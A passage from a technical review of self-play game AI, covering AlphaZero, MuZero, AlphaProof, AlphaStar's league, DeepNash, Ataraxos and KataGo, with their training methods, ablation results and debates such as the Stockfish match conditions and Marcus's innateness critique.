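| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 9 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses against Stockfish | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses against Stockfish |
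| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | 12 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo | won 91.2% against Elmo |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 13 days | 60 wins, 40 losses against AlphaGo Zero | won 61% against AlphaGo Zero |

Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs in computer chess and computer shogi, and both were already stronger than any human.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, which the Chess.com report *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match* emphasized. But 5,000 chips running for nine hours do as much work as one chip running for five years. At the preprint's figure of 40 milliseconds per move, they could play about 4 billion moves in nine hours. With 800 simulations per move, that is more than 3 trillion simulations, about twice the estimate for AlphaGo Zero's three-day run.

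The two papers differ most on Go. AlphaZero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 165,000 adjustments in the preprint and after 74,000 in the *Science* paper. The later run made the same number of adjustments in total but took nine times as many hours. It used the same number of chips to play games, so it probably had many more new games for each adjustment.

Silver and colleagues take the 61 per cent result as evidence that a general method can match one that used symmetry to multiply its data by eight. Extra computation seems to have made up for not using symmetry. Even in the shorter run, AlphaZero played 21 million games, while the three-day AlphaGo Zero it beat had played 4.9 million. Neither match was against the 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero, so the results don't show that AlphaZero was the strongest Go program DeepMind had built.

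The training games changed over time, as they had in Go. AlphaZero discovered the 12 chess openings that people play most often, and the share of its games using each one rose and fell during training. In shogi, it often played one of the two most common human openings but rarely the other.

### The dispute over the Stockfish match

Stockfish worked differently from AlphaZero. In 2017 it scored positions with a weighted sum of features that people had designed, such as king safety. Its *alpha-beta search* works out the result of best play by both sides, skipping lines that provably cannot affect the choice of move.

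Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, called the 2017 result "not particularly meaningful" in a statement that Pineta reposted on the chess site Lichess (*Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)*). Each program had exactly one minute per move. Romstad said that Stockfish's developers had put a lot of work into making it recognise critical moments and spend extra time on them, and that the fixed limit made this work useless. Another critic, Collados, quoted in The Register's *Checkmate* (2017), found the choice odd because most competitions give each player a total time for the whole game. DeepMind had said the settings corresponded to tournament conditions.

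Another complaint was that Stockfish had too little memory. It stores positions it has examined in a *hash table* to avoid examining them again, and DeepMind gave this table one gigabyte. If an entry takes about ten bytes, the table holds around 100 million positions, while Stockfish was searching 70 million a second. Chess for All Ages (2018), a blog, lists two further complaints from the discussion: Stockfish had no opening book of prepared moves and no endgame tablebase, a database of perfect play for positions with few pieces left. The blogger wasn't certain that either was true.

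The 2018 match met most of these objections. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and chess24 reported that Stockfish had the same configuration as in its world championship. AlphaZero won the match, which lasted 1,000 games instead of 100. It also won separate matches against a newer version of Stockfish, against Stockfish with a strong opening book, and from the opening positions of the 2016 championship.

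Counting a draw as half a point, AlphaZero scored 64 per cent in 2017 and 57 per cent in 2018. These scores correspond to Elo leads of about 100 and 50 points. The drop suggests that the critics were right that the first match favoured AlphaZero, although other conditions also changed and may not have had the same effect. AlphaZero still won under the improved conditions, which some had expected to reverse the result.

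No match could make the hardware equal, because Stockfish cannot use TPUs and AlphaZero is designed for them, so the comparison is between whole systems. AlphaZero examined far fewer positions than Stockfish in the 2018 match, about 60,000 a second compared with 60 million, and it still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

Much of AlphaZero's efficiency comes from using its network to choose which lines to examine. Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero also benefits from averaging the network's evaluations. Alpha-beta search takes maxima and minima instead, so large errors can reach the top of the tree. Suppose the network evaluates 100 equally good positions, each with an independent random error of typical size 0.1. The highest evaluation will usually be too high by about 0.25, while the average will be off by only about 0.01. Averaging does not reduce an error that the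 network makes in all 100 positions.

### MuZero: lookahead without the rules

AlphaZero's search, like AlphaGo Zero's, applies the rules at every step. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the rules there with a learned model. Their program, MuZero, has three functions that it learns together:

- s⁰ = h(observations) turns what the program has observed, such as the current and recent boards, into a list of numbers called the *hidden state*.
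- rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ) takes a hidden state and a possible move a, and predicts the immediate reward r and the next hidden state.
- pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ) gives a policy and a value for a hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does for a board.

The search then proceeds much as before, but instead of a board, each new node in the tree contains a hidden state computed by g.

Suppose the program draws move 40 from a stored game of Go for training. It turns that position into a hidden state, then applies g for each of the next five moves of the game without seeing the board again. After each move, training compares the predicted policy with the visit counts from the program's search at that point in the real game, and the predicted value with the final result. If the model fails to account for a capture, it will tend to predict the next moves and the winner badly, and training will adjust it. The hidden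 state only has to contain the information needed for these predictions, and doesn't have to record where the stones are.

Inside the tree, MuZero's search can include illegal moves, such as placing a stone on an occupied point. The network soon learns to give them very low probability because they never occur in the stored games. The search can also continue past the end of the game. Training treats a finished game as a state that never changes, so the network learns to keep predicting the same result.

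The environment still gives MuZero the legal moves in the actual position, the real position after each move, and the result of the game. People also used the rules to choose the network's input. In chess, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave the network the last 100 positions instead of eight so that it could predict draws correctly.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go, although its networks had 16 residual blocks instead of 20. In training, both programs used 800 simulations per move, which takes about a tenth of a second. When Schrittwieser and colleagues gave them up to ten seconds per move in Go, MuZero still matched AlphaZero. This is surprising because one might expect small errors in a learned model to accumulate in longer searches.

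The same algorithm also learned 57 Atari video games, most of which involve no learning opponent and so no self-play. Its median score was 2,041 per cent on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is a human tester's score, compared with 1,921 per cent for the best earlier program, R2D2. Extra search helped less than it did in Go. Scores rose slightly up to about 100 simulations and then levelled off, perhaps because the model was less accurate.

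A program therefore doesn't need a perfect simulator inside its search to play these board games at a superhuman level. But MuZero's training games all followed the exact rules, and it could play as many as it needed. AlphaZero can work out from the rules what follows from a move that nobody has played, while MuZero has to infer this from moves it has played. The difference matters most where real experience is hard to get. The main Atari result took 20 billion frames per game, or more than ten years of continuous play. A version that reused old experience by searching it again with newer networks took 200 million frames, or about 39 days, and reached a median score of 731 per cent.

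### What search contributes in training and in play

These programs use search to produce policy targets, to choose moves in training games and to choose moves in final play. AlphaGo Zero's results could not separate the effects of these three uses. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) tested versions of MuZero that used search for only some of them.

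The experiments used eight tasks: 9×9 Go, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, three video games (some similar to Pac-Man), and three simulated control problems, such as making a robot stand. A score of 0 corresponds to an untrained policy and 100 to full MuZero. The table gives the median score across tasks.

| Version | Training targets | Moves in training | Moves in final play | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
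| One-Step | one step of lookahead | raw policy | raw policy | 46.7 |
| Learn | full search | raw policy | raw policy | 68.5 |
| Data | one step of lookahead | full search | raw policy | 66.7 |
| Learn+Data | full search | full search | raw policy | 90.3 |
| Full MuZero | full search | full search | full search | 100 |

Most of the benefit came from search during training, which raised the score from 46.7 to 90.3 even though the final player did not search. Better targets and better training games helped by similar amounts, and using both helped more than using either alone. The targets mattered more in Go, Sokoban and one control task, and the choice of training moves mattered more in the other five tasks.

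Only 9×9 Go and a control task called Acrobot benefited strongly from search in final play. The result for Go is consistent with AlphaGo Zero, where search added 2,130 Elo points to the raw network. The median therefore understates how much search helps a trained program in Go, and an estimate based on Go alone would be too high for most other tasks.

Even a shallow search could be useful for training. Hamrick and colleagues limited the tree to two moves during training and still got reasonable results in Sokoban and Go, although deeper trees did better in both. Too many simulations made the results worse in many tasks.

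Another experiment shows how much the search depends on the policy. Hamrick and colleagues replaced the tree search at play with breadth-first search, which examines every move equally, and performance collapsed even with a perfect simulator. In Sokoban, looking at all five possible moves and choosing the one with the highest value was much worse than following the raw policy. This is probably because the network's values are unreliable after moves it rarely plays, since few such positions occur in its training data. A search that examines every move will therefore find some bad ones that the network overrates.

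The only two-player task was Go on a small board. Hamrick and colleagues measured strength in Go against Pachi, a program at the level of a strong amateur, and full MuZero won 72 per cent of its games. The percentages would probably be different for superhuman players on a full board.

### Trading training for search

If search improves play and training makes the network imitate search, more training should partly make up for less search, and vice versa. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this trade-off in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board with a chain of pieces. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 versions, and played 1,024 games between each pair.

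On the 9×9 board, a player trained with ten times as much computation needed only about one-fifteenth as much search during play to be equally strong. For example, it would need to search about four positions per move to match a player that searches 60. This trade-off ends when the search is down to a single position.

Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training. Jones's explanation for the result is that search only has to improve play in one position, while training has to improve it across all possible positions. But training is done once, and search is repeated for every move. A player that will play millions of games is therefore better off with more training, while one that will play a single important match may do better with more search.

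Apart from flat stretches at the beginning and end, each tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 Elo, so a player with twice as much as its opponent won roughly two-thirds of games. Jones compares this with a game in which each player draws one random number for each unit of computation, and the highest number wins. A player who draws twice as many numbers as the opponent has two-thirds of all the numbers, and therefore has the highest one two-thirds of the time. Perhaps players find strategies in a similar way, by trying more of them. The match isn't exact, because the random-number game would give only 400 Elo per tenfold increase, and Jones says it may be a coincidence.

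*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) extends this kind of result to other games. It expresses each player's strength as a number γ, so that a player's chance of winning is its γ divided by the sum of both players' γ. It reports that γ grows as a power of the computation spent on training. Jones's 500 Elo corresponds to a power of 1.25. Connect Four, Pentago, Oware and checkers all follow such laws, though some only over part of the range.

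The computation needed for perfect play in Hex rose about sevenfold with each extra row and column. Jones's best 9×9 players took about three hours to train on one graphics processor. At that rate, a 13×13 board would take 2,401 times as long, or about ten months, and a 19×19 board would take nearly 100,000 years. This extrapolation goes far beyond the measurements, but it illustrates how the same rules and method can yield perfect play on a small board and only strong play on a large one. Jones judged play to be perfect when the best networks did as well as MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on the boards tested, in matches against it, which is a weaker test than checking every position.

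### Marcus's objection

DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero as learning "without human knowledge" and starting *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. Marcus (2018), a psychologist, argues in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* that this is wrong. He says that what a mind can do depends on its built-in algorithms, its built-in ways of representing the world, its built-in knowledge, and its experience. A true blank slate would have no built-in representations or knowledge, and almost no built-in algorithms.

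Programmers supplied AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero with the tree search, the rules and the structure of the board. They also chose a network whose detectors recognise the same pattern anywhere on the board. Most of the team knew Go well, and one member, Fan Hui, had been European champion. Marcus concludes that the programs demonstrate "the power of building in the right stuff to begin with".

Part of this disagreement is over what *tabula rasa* means. In the *Science* paper, Silver and colleagues define it as having no domain-specific human knowledge or data apart from the rules. That definition allows a general search procedure, but Marcus's doesn't.

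Marcus also made a prediction that MuZero tests. DeepMind's earlier Atari program had neither rules nor tree search. Marcus thought a system that could play both Atari without prior knowledge and board games with built-in rules would probably need more innate machinery than either the Atari program or the board-game program had.

The prediction looks right about algorithms. MuZero kept AlphaZero's tree search and added a learned model, reward predictions, and a way to rescale values when scores have no fixed limit. But MuZero went the other way on knowledge, matching AlphaZero without having the rules in its search. The built-in part therefore became more general and less tied to any particular game, though it is not close to either a blank slate or the lists of innate concepts that Marcus recommends.

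Marcus was probably wrong about one detail, his view that tree search had little value in the Atari games because short-term tactics were usually enough. When Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's search-based training in *Ms. Pac-Man* with a standard method that learns the value of each action without search, and kept the network size and amount of training the same, the program learned more slowly and finished with a much lower score. Search improved training in that game, even though it added little when the trained program played.

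The main objection still holds, because nobody has removed the built-in search from MuZero and recovered its strength in Go. Even the One-Step version in Hamrick and colleagues' experiments looked one move ahead during training. Marcus also noted that each copy of AlphaZero could play only one game on one size of board, whereas a person who knows Go can play on a smaller board without relearning the game. MuZero learned the effects of moves for itself, but it also had to be trained separately for each game.

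### Successors with no opponent

Like a board game, a mathematical proof has fixed rules that determine which steps are valid and when the task is complete, but it has no opponent. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes *AlphaProof*, a Google DeepMind system that adapts AlphaZero's method to proofs in *Lean*, a language in which a computer checks every step. A network proposes the next step and estimates how many remain, a tree search explores the possibilities, and Lean checks whether the proof is valid. The system loses one point for each step, so it learns to prefer short proofs.

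A checked proof is more conclusive than a win in self-play, because a win may depend on a mistake by the opponent, and a stronger player might refute the same moves. Once a proof from AlphaProof has been checked, no stronger opponent can overturn it.

Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaProof needs an outside supply of problems to train on. Every game of chess starts from the same position, and the two players lead each other into new ones. Hubert and colleagues point out that mathematics has no single starting position from which everything else follows. Proving one theorem does not produce the next one to try. They therefore used a language model to translate about a million problems written in ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements, with several versions of each problem. Some translations were wrong, but a wrong statement can still be a useful exercise because AlphaProof tries to disprove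 statements as well as prove them.

An opponent that improves with the learner also keeps the games at a suitable level automatically. In AlphaProof, people had to design a rule for this, which a program called the matchmaker applies. The matchmaker gives priority to new problems and to those the system has solved in some recent attempts but not all. It gives less priority to problems the system always proves or never solves, and it drops statements once the system has disproved them. Partly solved problems are informative for the same reason that an equally matched opponent is.

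Polu, Han and colleagues (2023) had found earlier, in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, that a prover can work up to harder problems by alternating between searching for proofs and learning from them. No one had to put the problems in order, but their difficulty had to vary enough. This is stronger evidence than the Go experiments gave that a learner can work out its own order for the material but needs a source of material at the right levels.

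For very hard problems, even 80 million statements may include nothing close enough to help, so AlphaProof generates a new curriculum around the problem. A language model uses 791 example variants as a guide to write simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate results. The most promising ones are then used to generate more, which yields hundreds of thousands of variants for each problem. AlphaProof trains on these and on the original problem with the same method as before.

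On past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, excluding geometry, AlphaProof solved 43.7 per cent with 12 TPU-hours of search per problem and 58.3 per cent with 500 TPU-days of training on variants. The second figure took 1,000 times as much computation, so the comparison doesn't show that training on variants is more efficient. But increasing the search budget from two minutes to 12 hours, a factor of 360, had added only about ten points. At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, after two to three days of training on variants of each. With a separate system for geometry, the total was 28 out of 42, a silver-medal score. MiniMax's *MaxProof* lists several later systems that reached gold-medal level on the 2025 problems, including its own, which trains a verifier as well as a prover.

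*Learning on the Job* (Hübotter, Diaz-Bone and colleagues, 2025) describes another way to build a curriculum for one particular task. The system automatically selects the most relevant training data and continues to learn from it before attempting the task. Like AlphaProof, it has no opponent, but it picks from existing material while AlphaProof writes new problems.

AlphaProof started with far more human material than AlphaZero. Its network first trained on about 300 billion tokens, or word fragments, of code and mathematics, then on 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs. Those proofs also made up a tenth of each later training batch. Lean checked proofs by rules as fixed as those of chess, but AlphaProof had no opponent to create problems for it, so people and language models had to supply them.

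## StarCraft II and Stratego: training against more than the current self

AlphaZero trained only against its latest version, which was enough to make it superhuman in chess, shogi and Go. But in rock-paper-scissors, the same approach leads from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. The video game StarCraft II and the board game Stratego both hide information from the players, and their strategies can form similar cycles. Researchers dealt with this either by choosing additional opponents or by changing how the program learns from playing itself.

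### Responding to the average of the past

In *fictitious play*, which G. W. Brown published in 1951, the player responds to the average of all its strategies so far, rather than just its latest one.

Suppose the player starts with rock and, when two signs would do equally well, picks the one it did not just play. Its first response is paper. Its plays so far are then half rock and half paper, and paper is still the best reply. After one rock and two papers, scissors does as well as paper, so the player switches to scissors. It plays scissors three times, then rock three times, then paper three times, and repeats this pattern. The player still cycles, but the totals never differ by more than two. After 15 rounds it has played 4 rocks, 5 papers and 6 scissors, and after 300 rounds each sign's share is within half a percentage point of a third, its share at equilibrium.

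However, only the average strategy is safe, because the player's latest strategy always plays a single sign, which an opponent who knew it could beat every time. A program that relies on averaging must store its old versions and choose among them, or train another network to imitate their average. In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) object that storing every strategy takes a lot of memory and approximating the average introduces errors.

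### Whether cycles persist among strong players

Balduzzi and colleagues prove that the results of any symmetric two-player zero-sum game are the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. The transitive part is the difference between the players' ratings. In the cyclic part, each player's wins and losses cancel out. Suppose A beats B by three points on average, B beats C by three, and A and C draw. Averaging each player's results against all three, itself included, gives ratings of 1, 0 and −1. In the transitive part, A therefore beats B by one point, B beats C by one and A beats C by two. Subtracting this from the results leaves the cyclic part, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two points.

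In a purely transitive game, the same player would be best against every opponent, while in a purely cyclic game all players would be equally good on average, and any player who beat one opponent would lose to another. Balduzzi and colleagues expect cycles especially in games with simultaneous moves or hidden information.

Balduzzi and colleagues compared ways of choosing opponents in Colonel Blotto, a game in which each player secretly divides ten coins among three areas and tries to win the most areas. The final player from self-play did worse than the sets of players that the other methods produced. But the set of all players produced during self-play slightly outperformed the set from fictitious play. Self-play therefore seems to have produced useful strategies that the final player did not retain. In a second game, self-play came last even when its earlier players were included.

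Some of the same researchers later made a more optimistic prediction. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, picture a game as a top whose height is playing strength and whose width is the amount of cycling at that strength. They argue that people enjoy games in which practice pays off but many styles are viable, so the top is wide in the middle. Near the tip, skill decides the result and style hardly matters. (The bottom is narrow too, because few strategies lose to everything.)

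They prove that the middle is very wide. In Go, each player can fill half the board in an order that encodes an identity number. Both players then look up the two numbers in a table, and the player listed as the loser resigns. Each half has room for about 2^1000 different numbers, and the table can contain any pattern of results, including a cycle of 2^1000 players. But nobody who is trying to win plays like this, so the proof doesn't settle the hypothesis that cycles disappear among strong players.

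To test it, Czarnecki and colleagues built about 1,000 players for each of several small games, using searches of different depths and random seeds. They found the equilibrium mixture of all the players, set aside the players in it as a group, and repeated the process with the rest. A large group means that many different players are needed to cover one another's weaknesses. The groups were largest among players of middling strength and shrank towards the top, whereas in Blotto they kept growing.

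The researchers then simulated learning with a limited set of opponents. They started with the weakest players and repeatedly replaced the oldest with the weakest available player that beat the set on average. With small sets, the process cycled, but above a critical size, which depended on the game, it nearly always reached the strongest player.

This would explain why AlphaGo Zero needed only a single opponent. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that search, or a start from human games, places a player high on the spinning top, where fewer kinds of opponent are needed. But their evidence comes mostly from games such as tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and 4×4 Go, where search can get much closer to perfect play than it can on a full Go board. They also used data from StarCraft II, but those players had been trained to beat their predecessors, and the researchers acknowledge that this affects the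 shape. Superhuman Go programs have since lost to much weaker players, which is hard to reconcile with a narrow tip.

### AlphaStar's start from human games

In StarCraft II, players collect resources, construct buildings and command armies in real time, and they see only what is near their own units. A player loses when they have no buildings left. Each player picks one of three races (Protoss, Terran or Zerg), which have different units and need different strategies. A ten-minute game has thousands of steps, with about 10^26 possible actions at each step.

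Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) describe DeepMind's AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft II without search, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. They thought that self-play starting from random moves would have little chance of discovering new strategies. Suppose a program has learned to fight well with ground units. If it tries aircraft, it will handle them badly at first and lose more often, so training will steer it away from aircraft before it learns to use them well.

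AlphaStar began by imitating people. Vinyals and colleagues trained it on 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22 per cent, then on 16,000 wins by much stronger players. It ranked above 84 per cent of human players before it learned from its own games.

Human games continued to influence AlphaStar after that. Training penalised it for moving away from the imitator's choices. In some games it also earned extra reward, beyond the reward for winning, for following a human player's build order, meaning the first 20 buildings and units.

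### The league

DeepMind trained 12 networks at once and regularly saved frozen copies of them. The copies formed a league of almost 900 players, from which the networks drew opponents. The networks were of three types:

| Type | Opponents | Restarts from the human imitator |
|---|---|---|
| 3 main agents | 35% current main agents, 50% all saved players, 15% saved players that exploit them or that they can no longer beat | never |
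| 3 main exploiters | current main agents, or earlier versions if those are too strong | after each saved copy |
| 6 league exploiters | all saved players | after a quarter of saved copies |

A main exploiter looks for weaknesses in the current main agents, and a league exploiter looks for strategies that no saved player can beat. Neither has to play well in general. The main agents then train against copies of both. Restarting the exploiters helps them find a new weakness instead of refining the last one.

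AlphaStar chooses each saved player with a probability proportional to (1 − x)^p, where x is the learner's chance of beating that player and p is a setting. If a learner beats three saved players 90, 50 and 20 per cent of the time and p is 2, they make up about 1, 28 and 71 per cent of its games against them. Fictitious play would choose among the saved players equally, wasting many games on opponents that the learner nearly always beats. It would also let the learner neglect a rare but effective strategy, since one exploiter among hundreds of players hardly affects the average.

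For main exploiters and struggling main agents, AlphaStar instead uses x(1 − x), the expression from the Elo formula that favours evenly matched opponents. In the same example, it gives 18, 50 and 32 per cent.

The rules of StarCraft determine who wins a game, but DeepMind's researchers decided who plays whom. They chose the types of learner, the shares of games, the two formulas and the points at which exploiters restart. These choices determine the training distribution, even though the networks produce the games.

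### How good AlphaStar became

After 44 days of training in the league, AlphaStar played people anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official online service. Vinyals and colleagues report ratings of 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg. These ratings put it in Grandmaster, the game's highest league, and above 99.8 per cent of about 90,000 ranked players on the European server. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), it was the first AI to reach the highest league of a popular esport while playing the full game.

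This was not superhuman play. Dario Wünsch, a professional who advised the team, was rated higher, at about 6,335 on the same scale. An earlier version had won all ten of its games in two matches against Wünsch and another professional, but it was allowed to act faster and saw more of the map at once. Vinyals and colleagues point out that the anonymous games also don't show how exploitable AlphaStar was, because opponents could not study it over many games.

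### What human data and opponents contributed

DeepMind measured the effects of the training components in shorter runs with one race and one map. On the rating scale, a player that never acts scores 0, the easiest built-in program the researchers tested scores 418, and the "elite" one scores 603.

Without human data, AlphaStar reached only 149, well below even the easy program. The imitator alone reached 936. Training it further raised this to 1,020, adding the penalty for moving away from the imitator raised it to 1,400, and adding the human build orders raised it to 1,540. Continued guidance from human games therefore added much more than further training alone. A longer run without human data might have done better, but at this scale AlphaStar clearly did not repeat AlphaGo Zero's success with random starting weights.

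The choice of opponents had a smaller effect on ratings but a large one on forgetting:

| Opponents | Rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally (fictitious play) | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, favouring the hardest | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current self only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current self, half hardest past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play was almost as strong as the best mixture, but its win rate against its most difficult past version averaged only 46 per cent over the run. Fictitious play forgot much less but was far weaker. Its guarantee applies only in the long run, which a program with a limited budget may never reach. The mixture was at least as strong as plain self-play and forgot about as little as fictitious play.

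Adding main exploiters then raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The combined gain of 284 points is about a fifth of the 1,391 points that came from human data. It may somewhat overstate the improvement in general strength, because the test opponents included players from a full league, some of them exploiters. Nobody has tested whether a league would make superhuman Go programs harder to exploit.

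The finished league contained about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter and in which each player won at least 70 per cent of games against the next. Only about 200 such cycles involved main agents alone. The main agents were the stronger players, so this difference is consistent with the narrowing of the spinning top, but it could also come from the league's design. Only three of the 12 networks were main agents, and the exploiters trained to beat particular opponents, which tends to create cycles whatever the shape of the game.

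### DeepNash: changing the learning rule

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a 10×10 board and tries to capture the other's Flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until the piece fights. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of arrangements at more than 10^33, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em.

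Stratego's hidden pieces make AlphaZero's kind of search unsuitable, because the value of a move depends partly on what the player would have done with different pieces. A weak piece can scare off a strong one by advancing boldly, but only if the player sometimes advances strong pieces the same way. Good play has to be partly random, because a player that always chose the highest-value move would become predictable.

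DeepMind's Stratego program, DeepNash, uses no search and keeps no league. It plays itself, but Perolat and colleagues changed the reward. If r is the ordinary reward, the player receives

r − η·log(π / π_ref) + η·log(π′ / π′_ref)

Here π is the probability the player gave to the move it chose, and π_ref is the probability a fixed reference policy gives that move. The symbols with a dash are the same quantities for the opponent. The player loses reward for choosing a move more often than the reference does, and gains reward when the opponent does so. The constant η sets the size of both changes.

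In the unmodified game, learning can circle the equilibrium without reaching it. The penalties for departing from a reference policy damp this movement, so the two policies settle at a fixed point. The penalties also shift that point away from the equilibrium of the real game, so the method makes the point its new reference and starts again. In simple games, the successive points provably approach the equilibrium.

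Matching pennies shows how this works. Two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins if the coins match while the second wins if they differ. At equilibrium, each player shows heads half the time. Perolat and colleagues start with a reference policy that shows heads 99.9 per cent of the time for both players, with η set to 0.2. Learning settles at 89.6 per cent heads for the first player and 26.3 per cent for the second. Repeating the process with those policies as the new reference gives about 47 and 39 per cent, and a third round gives about 48 and 50. Unlike fictitious play, the method doesn't need to average old policies, because its final policy is itself close to equilibrium.

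In Stratego, a neural network only approximates these steps. Perolat and colleagues describe the result as an approximate equilibrium, but they say finding a best response is computationally intractable, so they could not measure how exploitable DeepNash was. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, also helped correct its weaknesses by looking for flaws in successive versions, and a filter removed unlikely moves and obvious mistakes during play.

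DeepNash won at least 97 per cent of its games against each of eight earlier programs. In April 2022 it won 42 of 50 ranked games against people on the website Gravon and placed third in both of the site's rankings. Sokota and colleagues, who built a competing system, argue that the Gravon results overstated its strength. Most strong players had left the site by then, and DeepNash's opponents didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy. DeepNash's record at the 2023 world championship supports their argument. It won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and its losses included games against most of the highest-ranked players it met.

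### Later programs that train against themselves

Sokota and colleagues' program, Ataraxos, reached superhuman strength. In 2025 it won 15, lost 1 and drew 4 of 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, whom they call the most decorated Stratego player of all time. The match lasted three weeks, and Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt. The match is a better test of exploitability than AlphaStar's anonymous games, though a person with 20 games may still miss a weakness that an opponent trained against the program would find.

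Like DeepNash, Ataraxos trains against itself, with extra terms that keep its policy from changing too abruptly. Training starts with large policy changes and a strong pull towards random moves, and both shrink on a schedule. When the researchers weakened the pull too quickly, the program improved fast but became predictable and often easy to exploit. The program stayed weaker than it could have been when they weakened the pull too slowly.

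Ataraxos also brings back search. A second network, trained on the program's own games, predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. The search plays out each candidate move under many such predictions, then adjusts the policy slightly for the current position. Search raised the program's rating from 2,095 to 2,218. But when Sokota and colleagues removed the term that keeps the search close to the original policy, the rating fell to 1,733, far below the rating without search. The search uses Ataraxos itself as the simulated opponent, and without that term it found moves that exploited this opponent's quirks but did not work against other players.

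Training Ataraxos took about 160 million games and less than $8,000 of computing, compared with 5.5 billion games and an estimated $3 million or more for DeepNash. So a game with hidden information does not necessarily require a league or an enormous budget. Ataraxos had essentially one opponent, its current self, but people still had to decide how strongly each batch of games should change it, because the win condition does not determine this, just as it does not determine which opponents to include in a league.

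A similar result followed in Generals.io, an online strategy game with hidden information. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program for seven days on four graphics processors, using plain self-play with rewards based only on wins and losses. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The best version to deploy was a running average of recent networks' weights, rather than the latest network. Such averaging is only loosely related to fictitious play, because averaging two networks' weights produces a new player that need not behave like a mixture of the two.

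## KataGo: choosing which positions self-play practises

DeepMind varied what AlphaStar practised by choosing its opponents. A Go program can vary its practice while playing only its current self, by starting some games from positions other than the empty board. KataGo, an open-source Go program that David Wu released in 2019 while at the trading firm Jane Street, does this in a small share of its games. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) calls KataGo the strongest publicly available Go program at the time.

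### What Wu added to AlphaZero's method

In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu keeps AlphaZero's basic loop, starting from random play and using no human games. Most of his changes extract more information from each game.

From a finished game, AlphaZero's network learns only who won. KataGo's network also learns to predict the final score and which player will own each point of the board. Suppose the program loses because a group of ten stones in one corner died when it expected the group to live. The result alone doesn't show where the mistake was, so the network has to work that out from many similar games. If the network also predicts ownership, its large errors fall on those ten points. This information comes from the scoring rule, so AlphaZero could have used it too, but its training reduced the score to a win or a loss. KataGo also predicts the opponent's next move, but only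 in training.

Wu also varied the amount of search. Value targets need many games, but policy targets need long searches, because a short search rarely departs from the network's first guess. KataGo therefore runs a full search on a quarter of its turns and a quick search on the rest, and trains only on the turns with a full search. For most of the 2019 run, full searches covered up to 1,000 positions and quick ones up to 200, an average of 400 per turn. Compared with running a full search on every turn, the same computation produces two and a half times as many games but about 60 per cent as many policy targets.

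A third change concerns the random noise that AlphaGo Zero added to its move probabilities. Wu noticed that a good move might get a visit because of the noise, look bad at first and never get another. KataGo gives every visited move at least √(2·P·ΣN) visits, where P is the move's probability after the noise and ΣN is the total number of visits. With 1,000 total visits and P at 0.02, that is about six. KataGo then removes these extra visits from the policy target unless the move turned out to be good, so that the network doesn't learn to imitate the noise.

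Wu also changed the network. Some layers compute averages and maxima over the whole board, which lets the small local detectors respond to distant stones. Hand-made inputs count liberties, mark areas that are provably safe, and show which stones the opponent can capture in a ladder and which moves would start one. An ordinary procedure reads each ladder to the end and gives the network the result.

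To measure these effects, Wu trained versions without each component for about two days:

| Component removed | Elo | Time to reach that Elo, relative to full KataGo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,329 | 1.00 |
| Forced visits and their removal from the target | 1,276 | 1.25 |
| Prediction of the opponent's reply | 1,255 | 1.30 |
| Varied search | 1,242 | 1.37 |
| Hand-made inputs and two small endgame shortcuts | 1,168 | 1.55 |
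| Whole-board layers | 1,153 | 1.60 |
| Ownership and score targets | 1,139 | 1.65 |

The factors multiply to about nine. Wu thinks this is too low, because several components were still becoming more useful when the short runs ended. Hand-made knowledge of Go accounts for a factor of only about 1.5. Wu did not test the ladder input separately.

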